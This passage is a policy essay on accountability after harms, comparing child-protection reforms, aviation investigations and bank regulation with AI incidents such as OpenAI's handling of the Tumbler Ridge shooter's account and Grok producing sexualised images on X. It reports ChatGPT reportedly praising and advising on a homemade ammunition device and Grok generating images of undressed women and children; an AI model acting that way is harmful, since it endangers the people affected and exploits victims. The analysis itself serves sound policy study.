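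The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test, because a company had profited from the design. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Safety investigators examined the flight-control software and the assumptions behind it as well as the pilots' actions, while prosecutors and families pursued Boeing separately. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the American regulator. Relatives of the dead objected that the agreement spared the company a trial. Prosecutors did put one former Boeing pilot on trial, but a jury acquitted him.

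Families can still seek accountability when there is a safety investigation, although even a good investigation does not guarantee that they will get the accountability they want. In aviation, investigations and lawsuits often run at the same time. "Investigation before blame" is best understood as a rule that investigators should explain a decision before they criticise it, and it does not require families to wait before suing.

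The aviation model also depends on evidence of a kind that AI companies can currently destroy. Airliners must carry flight recorders, and investigators can take possession of the wreckage. For AI, a law could require every company in the chain to preserve its logs, test results and contracts after a serious harm, and let both investigators and courts obtain them. The law could then keep employees' statements to investigators confidential, so that a manager could admit why she switched off a filter. But a family might never hear that admission, even if it was the clearest evidence that she had known the risk.

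## Would sharing more information have prevented the harm?

A law that preserves chat logs helps investigators, but it protects a child only if somebody reads the logs in time and can act on them. All four views depend on information reaching people who can use it. An accountable owner has to receive the warnings, and companies that divide the duties need one another's test results. Lawsuits and investigations prevent the next injury only if the people building the next product learn what went wrong with the last one. People working in English child protection have spent more than twenty years trying to get agencies to share information, but there is surprisingly little evidence about whether this makes children safer.

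### ContactPoint and its successor

After Victoria Climbié's death, the government built ContactPoint, a directory of the roughly 11 million children in England. Each entry gave a child's name, address and date of birth, along with contact details for the parents, school, family doctor and other services working with the child. It held no case notes. A nurse worried about a bruise could quickly find out that a social worker in another borough was working with the child, but she still had to call to learn why.

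ContactPoint cost £224 million to set up and about £41 million a year to run. Critics worried about security, since several hundred thousand people were to have access. Ross Anderson, Ian Brown, Eileen Munro and colleagues argued in *Children's Databases* (2006), a report for the Information Commissioner, that officials were widening their focus from about 50,000 children at substantial risk of serious harm to three or four million with some welfare problem, and that the children in most danger would get less attention as a result.

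The first areas began using ContactPoint in 2009, and a new government switched it off in August 2010, calling it disproportionate. It hadn't run long enough to show whether it protected anyone. The best evidence for sharing remains Munro's finding that few inquiries after 1979 criticised agencies for failing to share what they knew.

ContactPoint might not have saved Victoria. The services knew her as Anna, the name Kouao gave them, and she never went to school in England. The directory could have shown a hospital that several boroughs had files on "Anna", but many of the missed chances Laming described involved people who already had her file.

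The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 is another attempt to improve information sharing, this time without a central directory. It requires agencies to share information relevant to a child's welfare with others who could use it, unless sharing would do the child more harm than good. This duty was due to begin in September 2026. The Act also lets ministers choose a single identifier, a number that every service would put on its records about a child, so that staff do not confuse two children or miss one whose name has changed. Introducing the identifier requires further regulations, and the government has been testing the NHS number for this use.

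The duty would probably have removed one obstacle in Southport, where Early Help withheld its assessment of AR when his father refused consent. But the duty could not have made AR's last school open the file it had already received.

### Sara Sharif was already known

The Victoria Climbie Foundation, a charity founded by Victoria's parents, objects in its *VCF Response to Child Safeguarding Practice Review for Sara Sharif* (2025) to what it calls an obsession with "invisible" and "hidden" children. Sara was neither, since the council knew her and already had the power to investigate.

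The charity points out that the Surrey team made police checks only when someone had directly accused an adult, although the checks were supposedly standard for such referrals. Managers said social workers could in theory ask for more time on a case, but the constant flow of requests made this unlikely. The charity wants the government to reduce the flow by tackling poverty and restoring services for families, and fears that new powers and duties will only add to it.

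This is a strong objection to relying on a duty to share. In March 2023 the police could not have volunteered what they knew about Sara's father, because they did not know about the bruises, so somebody at the council had to ask. It is a weaker objection to the identifier, which could cut a police check to seconds and so help most in an office where nobody has time. But someone would still have to think about the results.

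### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Employees reviewed the account, and the company banned it. The employees considered telling the police but decided they had not seen "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for doing so. CP24 reported this from a letter that Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, later sent to a Canadian minister. According to the Wall Street Journal, the account's conversations included scenarios of gun violence and alarmed staff.

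On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 before killing herself.

OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account only after police named her. Its systems for keeping out banned users had missed the account, which it then gave to the police. In her letter, O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, a direct contact for Canadian police and a stronger protocol for referrals. She wrote that under the new protocol, the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

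In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). By then the family of a seriously injured girl had sued.

Thirty more lawsuits came at the start of September. Eby said OpenAI had caused them by walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued later that month. By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits and had asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The company argues that it had no duty to warn anyone and that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as speech.

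The official investigations have been slower. In July, the Canadian police described theirs as "active and ongoing" (Hitchins, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation*), and it was still under way in the autumn. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating, but OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

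In February, Eby suggested that the public would eventually see the chat transcripts through some kind of public inquiry, but the lawsuits may make them public sooner. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the transcripts sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

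### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

OpenAI had trained the model, ran the app and held the conversations, so the warning did not have to pass between companies to reach people who could act on it. Its employees read the conversations and discussed calling the police, which shows that the company had the information and understood why it might matter.

Neither OpenAI nor the police had all the information, though. Police said after the shooting that officers had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. The best argument that sharing would have helped is that an officer who knew about the guns would have read a report from OpenAI differently from an employee in California who did not.

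The threshold kept the two pieces of information apart. Requiring "imminent" planning makes sense for a company that can keep watching and call the police when a plan takes shape. But once OpenAI banned the account, it did not expect to see anything more from its user. The ban was rather like closing a case in Southport, where each agency finished its own part while the danger continued. Van Rootselaar went on using ChatGPT through another account, which nobody at OpenAI had connected with her.

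It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. O'Leary's statement that the company would now refer the account is weak evidence that it was, because anyone who rewrites a threshold after a disaster will make sure it covers that disaster. The plaintiffs make a stronger claim, that two of the employees who reviewed the account believed Van Rootselaar was a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If documents from June 2025 confirm this, the employees' concern was not a product of hindsight. A court would still need to know how often reviewers made such recommendations and what became of the other users.

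A threshold that was too high is therefore the most likely failure on the present evidence, but a lower one might not have prevented the killings. Police in Southport received repeated reports about AR, and when they found him with a knife, they took him home. If officers had visited the house in Tumbler Ridge in the summer of 2025, they might have removed any guns there, or they might have just talked to someone at the door and left.

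Sharing information may also be only part of the case. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called Van Rootselaar's homemade ammunition device "super cute" and later advised her on how to improve it. Corley said a central issue was how the chatbot responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. If the reports are right, OpenAI could have reduced the danger without sharing any information, by stopping ChatGPT from helping her.

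### Ten thousand alarms

A company that lowers its threshold will refer more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are dangerous, and an automatic filter catches 90 per cent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The filter would flag 90 dangerous users and 9,999 others.

The filter correctly flags 90 dangerous users, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 users who are not dangerous, which is 9,999 people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 alarms is therefore real. If police officers spent four hours on each alarm, they would need about 40,000 hours, or more than twenty officers working full time for a year. If only 10 users in the million were dangerous, about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

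A more sensitive filter raises more false alarms for each dangerous user it finds. Suppose it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous users but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The company finds five more dangerous people but also gets 9,999 more false alarms, or about 2,000 for each additional dangerous person found.

OpenAI has employees review what its systems flag, which helps a great deal. Suppose reviewers forward 80 per cent of the real alarms to the police and only 5 per cent of the false ones. The police would receive 572 names, about one in eight of them belonging to a dangerous user. Now suppose the police already hold a worrying record, such as a gun seizure, for half of the dangerous users and 1 per cent of the others. If officers gave priority to people with such a record, they would have 41 to visit first, 36 of them dangerous.

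| Who gets attention | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the filter flags | 90 | 9,999 | 10 |
| Everyone a more sensitive filter flags | 95 | 19,998 | 5 |
| Those the reviewers pass on from the first filter | 72 | 500 | 28 |
| Those who also have a worrying police record | 36 | 5 | 64 |

The last row is the strongest case for sharing information, because two weak signals together can single out a person whom neither would alone. The calculation assumes the signals are independent. If the filter and the police both tend to flag people with mental illness, for instance, the combination will be much less accurate than it looks. Reaching the 41 people also means giving the police the names of 500 who are no danger to anyone, and officers who visit only the 41 will miss most of the people they are looking for.

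The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Sending armed officers to the home of a teenager who was writing a horror story could be dangerous, while sending the teenager a helpline number would do almost no harm. A company can sensibly set a low threshold for offering the helpline number and a higher one for contacting the police.

All of these methods start by scanning everyone's conversations. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article about proposed Canadian legislation, argues that this will discourage people from asking chatbots about mental illness, crime or extremism. OpenAI was already scanning conversations before the shooting, so any further discouragement would come from the greater chance that a police officer reads them.

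### Canada's proposed threshold

Eby argued that companies should not set their own thresholds and asked for a national minimum. The federal government's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would partly meet this request. It would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and require it to publish guidelines on when social media and chatbot services should notify the national police. Under the bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, the guidelines would concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

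That standard requires neither a plan nor an imminent attack, so it is well below OpenAI's 2025 threshold and could cover many of the 9,999 people in the example. The bill requires the regulator to take privacy and freedom of expression into account, so the guidelines might be narrower.

But they would only be guidelines. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but complained that it lacked a requirement her government had requested, that companies report violent content to the police (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill also states that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. A company that doesn't search would have nothing to report. OpenAI did search, and it now faces 41 lawsuits over what its employees saw.

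The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* would place its duties on operators of chatbot services with many users, though ministers could add smaller services that pose a significant risk. The maker of a homework app and the developer that supplies its model might therefore have no duties under the bill. Chatbot operators would also need emergency measures for users in crisis.

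Parliament has not yet passed the bill. In early December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

### Who must report an AI incident

Most incidents involving AI products concern a fault in the product rather than a dangerous user, and false alarms about faults do less harm. If a toy company tells its model supplier that a toy bear gives dangerous answers after half an hour, a mistaken report would not send police to anyone's home. The supplier can check the report by repeating the conversation.

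The law requires little of this reporting between companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to report to the state. The EU's AI Act requires some reporting between companies, but mainly under its rules for high-risk systems, which have been postponed. The Consumer Product Safety Act, an older American law, covers more of the supply chain.

| Rule | Who must report | Who receives the report | When |
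|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | A national authority | Within 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | The provider first, then the seller and the authority | Immediately |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model developer | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | The manufacturer, importer, distributor and shop | The Consumer Product Safety Commission | Within 24 hours of learning of a reportable hazard |

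The American law deals well with the problem of many hands. Every company from the manufacturer to the shop must report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, unless it actually knows that the regulator already has adequate information. A shop therefore cannot assume that the manufacturer has reported the defect.

However, the Consumer Product Safety Commission mainly deals with physical hazards such as fires and choking. A talking bear that tells a child where to find knives might fall within its remit, but an AI tutor that overlooks a frightened boy probably would not. The law also does not clearly cover a company that only supplies a model over the internet.

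None of these rules requires a model developer to warn its other customers when one of them finds a fault. If the homework app's deployer had told the developer about the six children its filter had found, the developer could have kept this to itself while hundreds of other firms went on building products for children with the same model. A rule requiring developers to report serious faults to every customer using the affected model would cost much less than scanning conversations, and it would not identify any child.

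### Privacy, trade secrets and competition

Companies often give privacy as a reason for not sharing information. They are right to keep a child's conversations private, but privacy is a poor reason for not reporting a fault. The homework app's developer does not need the boy's name or his words to learn that its model misses hints of distress after forty exchanges.

The law usually allows companies to share even individual conversations in an emergency. European data protection law lets a company share personal data without consent when necessary to protect someone's life. The US Stored Communications Act generally stops the services it covers from disclosing their users' messages, but lets them do so to the authorities if they believe in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI cited the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs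 sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT.

The legal position on sharing information is less clear outside an emergency, and a child's distress often builds up slowly. Judges have also struck down sharing rules that were too loose, as the UK Supreme Court did in 2016 with part of Scotland's named person scheme.

Trade secrets are a greater obstacle to sharing information about faults. Detailed test results can reveal how a company trained its model, or that a rival's model is safer. Regulators can receive such material in confidence, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. Sharing results with customers is harder because they may also buy from the developer's competitors. A contract could allow a customer to use the results only for safety work.

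Competition law generally lets developers exchange technical information about a danger, but not their prices or product plans. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A shared list of banned customers would be legally riskier. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all refused to supply FoloToy because its name was on such a list, the toy company could complain of a boycott. The developers would be safer if they exchanged evidence and each decided for itself whether to supply a customer.

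Technology companies already tell one another about accounts that have broken their rules against child sexual exploitation, through a programme called Lantern that began in 2023. A similar programme for violent threats could catch people who move from one chatbot to another, but it would not have caught Van Rootselaar, who came back to the same company.

### A duty to warn

The last of Fulford's 67 recommendations after Southport was that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, should review whether certain people should have a legal duty to warn others or report a crime. Doughty Street Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase One Report*, by lawyers for the bereaved families, treats this recommendation as potentially the most important. People are generally not liable in English law for failing to protect a stranger, and in a series of cases since 2015 the courts have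 applied this rule even to police forces that knew of a serious danger and did not act.

The lawyers think public bodies are now protected too much. The recommendation could also affect private individuals, such as AR's parents or a taxi driver. It could obviously affect an AI company too, though Fulford was not writing about one.

California has imposed a duty of this kind on psychotherapists since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976. A patient at a university clinic had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. The state's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person their patient threatens.

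According to McIntyre, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Even if the comparison holds, it may not make OpenAI liable, because California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. It is not yet clear whether Van Rootselaar identified anyone in her conversations before the ban.

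Requiring more information sharing may also cause harm. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients had increased homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggested that patients may stop confiding in therapists who might report them, and that therapists may avoid patients who seem dangerous. This is one study of a rare outcome, and states that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways. But reporting could drive people away from monitored chatbots even more easily, because a person who fears that OpenAI will call the police can download a model and run it at home, where no company sees the conversation.

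## Does naming an owner change what gets done?

Passing on a warning helps only if someone at the other end has to act on it. England gave every council someone with that duty after Victoria Climbié's death. When Laming's report came out in January 2003, her father said that sacking junior staff would not make the problems disappear, then asked, "How about the people at the top?" (Laurance, 2003, *A disgraceful catalogue of failure*).

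He had reason to ask. Haringey's director of social services had moved to the same job in another London borough, according to Community Care. In 1985 Brent had sacked two social workers and a court officer the day after the Jasmine Beckford inquiry reported. The inquiry's chair later said that perhaps only one of the social workers deserved to be sacked. In Maria Colwell's case, the director told the inquiry that if anyone was blamed it should be him, but the report hardly acknowledged his offer.

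### One director for each council

The Children Act 2004 required every English council with children's services to appoint a Director of Children's Services, responsible for both education and children's social care. Councils had usually given those jobs to two people. Laming had proposed a stronger post, whose holder would have answered to a board of all the local services, but the Act made the director an officer of the council. Police forces and health bodies had to cooperate with the council, but the director could not give orders to a detective or a paediatrician.

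In 2008 the Audit Commission, then the watchdog for local public spending, carried out an early review of children's trusts, the partnerships through which directors were supposed to coordinate other agencies. It found little evidence that the trusts had improved children's lives, and much confusion about what they were for.

The job was also very broad. Many of the first directors came from education and had never managed child protection. In his second report, in 2009, Laming said such directors must appoint a senior manager with that experience. As budgets fell after 2010, a substantial minority of councils also put the director in charge of adult social care. In her 2011 review, Munro urged councils to think hard before adding to the role.

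Directors stay in post for only about three years, judging by their professional association's count of several dozen changes in a typical year among roughly 150 councils. Councils with poor inspection results tend to have had several directors, but directors also lose their jobs over poor results, so it is hard to tell which came first.

Nobody can compare councils with and without a director, because the law required every council to have one. The post settled who answers for a council's own work, but it did not stop Surrey's staff from mishandling Sara Sharif's referral or give anyone in Southport authority over the mental health service.

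### Sharon Shoesmith

Peter Connelly, first known to the public as Baby P, died in Haringey in August 2007, aged 17 months, with more than fifty injuries. He was on the child protection register, and professionals had seen him about sixty times. Sharon Shoesmith, a former teacher, was the borough's Director of Children's Services.

After the trial of the adults in his home ended in November 2008, the *Sun* newspaper collected more than a million signatures on a petition to dismiss the professionals involved. Ed Balls, the minister responsible for children's services, ordered an urgent inspection. On 1 December the inspectors reported that Haringey's services were inadequate, and Balls announced at a press conference the same day that he was removing Shoesmith. Haringey dismissed her a week later without compensation.

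In May 2011 the Court of Appeal ruled that Balls and Haringey had both acted unlawfully, because neither had given her a fair chance to answer the case against her. Her claim against Ofsted, the inspectorate, failed. Lord Justice Maurice Kay wrote that accountability "is not synonymous with 'Heads must roll'". The court did not decide whether she had run the department well. Haringey eventually paid a settlement reported at more than £600,000.

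The public had seen someone senior held responsible, but Shoesmith had not controlled everything that went wrong. Police had investigated Peter's injuries, and a hospital doctor had examined him two days before he died. She managed neither the police nor the doctor, and no head of the police or health bodies lost their job in the same way.

Outside inspection had not helped much either. Ofsted had rated Haringey's children's services "good" in 2007, in an assessment that relied heavily on documents and data from the council. A year later, when the outcome was known and inspectors visited in person, the rating was "inadequate". The services may have deteriorated, but more likely the earlier assessment had missed a good deal.

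### More children in the family courts

Council applications to take children into care in England rose by more than a third in a year, from about 6,500 in 2008–09 to about 8,800 in 2009–10, and passed 11,000 in 2012–13. Community Care's *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry chair reflects on social work, 21 years on* describes the change as an apparent shift to more risk-averse practice.

Cooper's *A short psychosocial history of British child abuse and protection* quotes Munro's 2010 account of an earlier instance of this pattern. In the decades after Maria Colwell's death, she wrote, professionals gradually lowered their threshold for intervening so as not to miss another such child. This drew in more families with little actual abuse, and she thought the mass removals in Cleveland and Orkney were an unsurprising result.

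Applications may instead have risen because councils stopped leaving children in danger. Cafcass, which provides children's guardians for the family courts, asked guardians about applications made in the weeks after the trial. The guardians thought most were appropriate and that councils should have brought some sooner. Judges also continued to reject very few applications outright. But guardians and judges see only the families whom councils bring to court, and they had seen the same press coverage as the councils, which may have influenced their views. Some of the rise was also a recovery, because new court procedures and a steep increase in fees had depressed applications in mid-2008.

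Enquiry figures give more support to the defensive explanation. Councils opened about 89,000 section 47 enquiries in 2009–10 and 160,000 in 2014–15, while new child protection plans rose only from about 44,000 to 62,000. The number of enquiries that produced no plan therefore more than doubled, from roughly 45,000 to 98,000, a trend the social work researcher Andy Bilson has highlighted. Some of those families may have received other help, but social workers were carrying out more enquiries for each child they judged to need a plan.

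Both explanations can be right, because the care applications and the enquiries concern different families. Councils may have corrected a mistake in the worst cases while investigating too many of the milder ones. They had less money for both, as spending on children's services fell 9 per cent in real terms between 2010–11 and 2015–16, according to Community Care. Families who needed support before a crisis bore much of the cut.

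### A named person for every Scottish child

Scotland tried to put the owner much closer to the child. Under a 2014 Act, everyone under 18 would have had a "named person", usually a health visitor before school age and a head teacher or other senior teacher afterwards. The named person would advise the family, help them get services and raise concerns with other agencies.

The design dealt with some weaknesses of the English director's role. Other public bodies would have had to help a named person who asked, within limits. When a child moved, the old named person's organisation would have had to pass relevant information to the new one, the kind of handover that failed in Southport. Highland Council had tested an early version, and researchers who studied it described earlier help and less duplication. They could not separate the effect of the named person from Highland's other changes at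 the time.

Campaigners and parents objected to the state assigning an official to families with no problems. In July 2016, a month before the scheme was due to begin across Scotland, the UK Supreme Court ruled on their challenge and held that the Act's information-sharing provisions breached the right to private and family life. The court accepted that the aim was legitimate, but the Act told professionals to share information that was likely to be relevant to a child's "wellbeing", a far lower threshold than risk of significant harm, and gave families too little protection. For example, a teenager might not learn that a doctor had passed on something said in confidence.

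Scottish ministers tried to repair the statutory named person scheme with a new bill and a code of practice. They never produced a code that professionals found workable, and they abandoned the scheme in September 2019. Nobody therefore knows whether the full scheme would have protected children, although many Scottish councils still provide named persons under ordinary data protection law. The attempt did show that naming an owner for every child can require a great deal of information about children who are in no danger.

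### Why the death figures cannot settle it

Cooper cites 2010 research by Colin Pritchard and Richard Williams suggesting that deaths related to child abuse in the UK had been falling for thirty years, and faster than child deaths in general. Front-line staff meanwhile felt the system was close to collapse.

The decline in child deaths from assault began long before England had Directors of Children's Services. Better emergency medicine may account for part of it, since children who survive an assault are not counted. Poverty, family size and drug use also changed.

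The numbers are also too small for researchers to detect the effect of most reforms. If an average of 50 children were killed each year, chance alone would move the count between about 36 and 64 in nineteen years out of twenty. If a reform then saved five children a year, researchers would need roughly fifteen years of figures before it and fifteen after it for an even chance of detecting the difference, and everything else that affects the death rate would have to stay the same throughout. Laming told Community Care in 2024 that he was no longer sure whether child protection had improved since his first report.

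### Senior managers in banks

Britain's Senior Managers Regime offers evidence from business. In a December 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest financial firms, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. That figure is probably too high, because the firms were answering their own regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, had found in 2019 that many banks took senior managers' accountability seriously but often could not explain what misconduct would look like in their own business.

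By the spring of 2023, seven years after the regime began, the regulators had fined only two senior managers of banks under its conduct rules. They fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 in 2023. The low number of fines could mean that managers behaved better or that misconduct was hard to prove, and the survey does not show which.

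Abarca's case is more useful for AI because it concerned a supply chain. In April 2018 TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. A sister company, SABIS, had built the platform with dozens of subcontractors. SABIS assured TSB that it was ready, but the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to check this or to find out whether the subcontractors were ready.

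The homework app's deployer is in a similar position when its fine-tuner reports good test results. A manager there does not need to understand the model to ask whether anyone tested long conversations, just as Abarca did not need to write the bank's software to question SABIS.

The fine was small compared with the £48.65 million the regulators had already imposed on TSB, and it came five years after the failure. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed reducing the regime's paperwork, aiming eventually to halve the burden on firms, while keeping the principle that named managers answer for their areas.

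### Grok on X

The chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to edit a photograph and it publishes the result. When users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, Elon Musk's xAI both made Grok and owned X, so nobody had to trace a supplier or wait for another company to act. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made.

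In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from the Grok account in the next nine days, fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised pictures of women.

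The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, produced a higher estimate. It judged 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, and estimated a total of about three million sexualised images over eleven days. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated 23,000 overall, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Its definition included swimwear, and it did not look at what users had typed, so, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, the total mixes altered photographs of real people with images of invented ones. For the same reason, not all of the 23,000 were necessarily illegal, but even the lowest estimates describe abuse on a very large scale.

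X could act quickly once it chose to. On 8 January it limited the image tools on the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later it said nobody could use the account to show real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting explicit material.

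The company had prepared badly for a risk that it alone controlled. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its own service every year. None of the three assessments X had published mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok, whether it was part of X or a related system.

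The corporate group, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, disputes that it was careless. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the group's AI business told the Associated Press it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Virginia and Oregon, which sued on 23 November 2026, allege the opposite. Virginia's attorney general says the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a product that was behind its rivals. No court has yet tested either account, but X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January, while the images were spreading.

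### Eleven months of investigation

Governments were able to put pressure on X before they reached a verdict. Malaysia's nationwide restriction on Grok took effect on 12 January, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation the same day, and X announced its stricter limits within days. The timing suggests that government pressure mattered, although the company was also facing public anger and bad publicity.

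The law then treated X and Grok separately, although Musk's company had combined them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the regulator could investigate the sharing of images on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act generally covers what users share with one another or find through a search, and a private exchange with a chatbot is neither. In February, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, opened a wider investigation that covers both companies and the development and use of Grok.

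As of early December 2026, Ofcom has made no finding against X over the images. In October it narrowed its inquiry to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it must first issue a provisional decision and let X respond. The European Commission's own investigation, opened on 26 January, is also unfinished. The €120 million fine that X is contesting in the EU's General Court concerns its blue checkmarks, not Grok (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The US government has applied to support X in that case.

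Ofcom has had one clear success, on a different fault. In February and March its researchers planned to test X and Grok from accounts that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator's evidence revealed a flaw in X's age checks that let some unverified users reach pornography. X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised this. As the owner, X could have fixed the flaw earlier, but Ofcom found it first.

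Other outsiders have had less access. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that the company blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images made without consent. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 for collecting data from its platform. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

### When an owner helps

X controlled the whole chain, so it could stop the images, but that control did not make it look for the danger beforehand. The directors in English councils, by contrast, had strong reason to fear the next death but could not direct the police or doctors whose work might prevent it. Naming an owner is most likely to help when the same person or company has both the power to act and a reason to use it.

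The owner's reason to act has to come from someone who can check the owner's account. X left Grok out of its own risk reports, and Haringey did well in an assessment based largely on its own paperwork. Ofcom learned more about the age checks by gathering its own evidence. Its lack of power over the standalone Grok service suggests that the regulator's authority should also cover everything the owner controls. Otherwise the owner can move the dangerous feature to a place where nobody has the power to investigate it, or leave it there.

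What an owner has to answer for also matters. Abarca was penalised for failing to make particular checks, and another executive can learn from his case to question a supplier's assurances. Shoesmith lost her post before anyone had heard her defence. Another director could learn from that to avoid being in charge when a child died, or to fall back on the defensive caution that Munro describes. A fair hearing partly protects the owner, but it also lets the next owner learn what to do differently.

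This scrutiny can happen before a disaster. X's risk reports were public before December 2025, and the European Commission could have asked why a chatbot built into the platform was missing from them.
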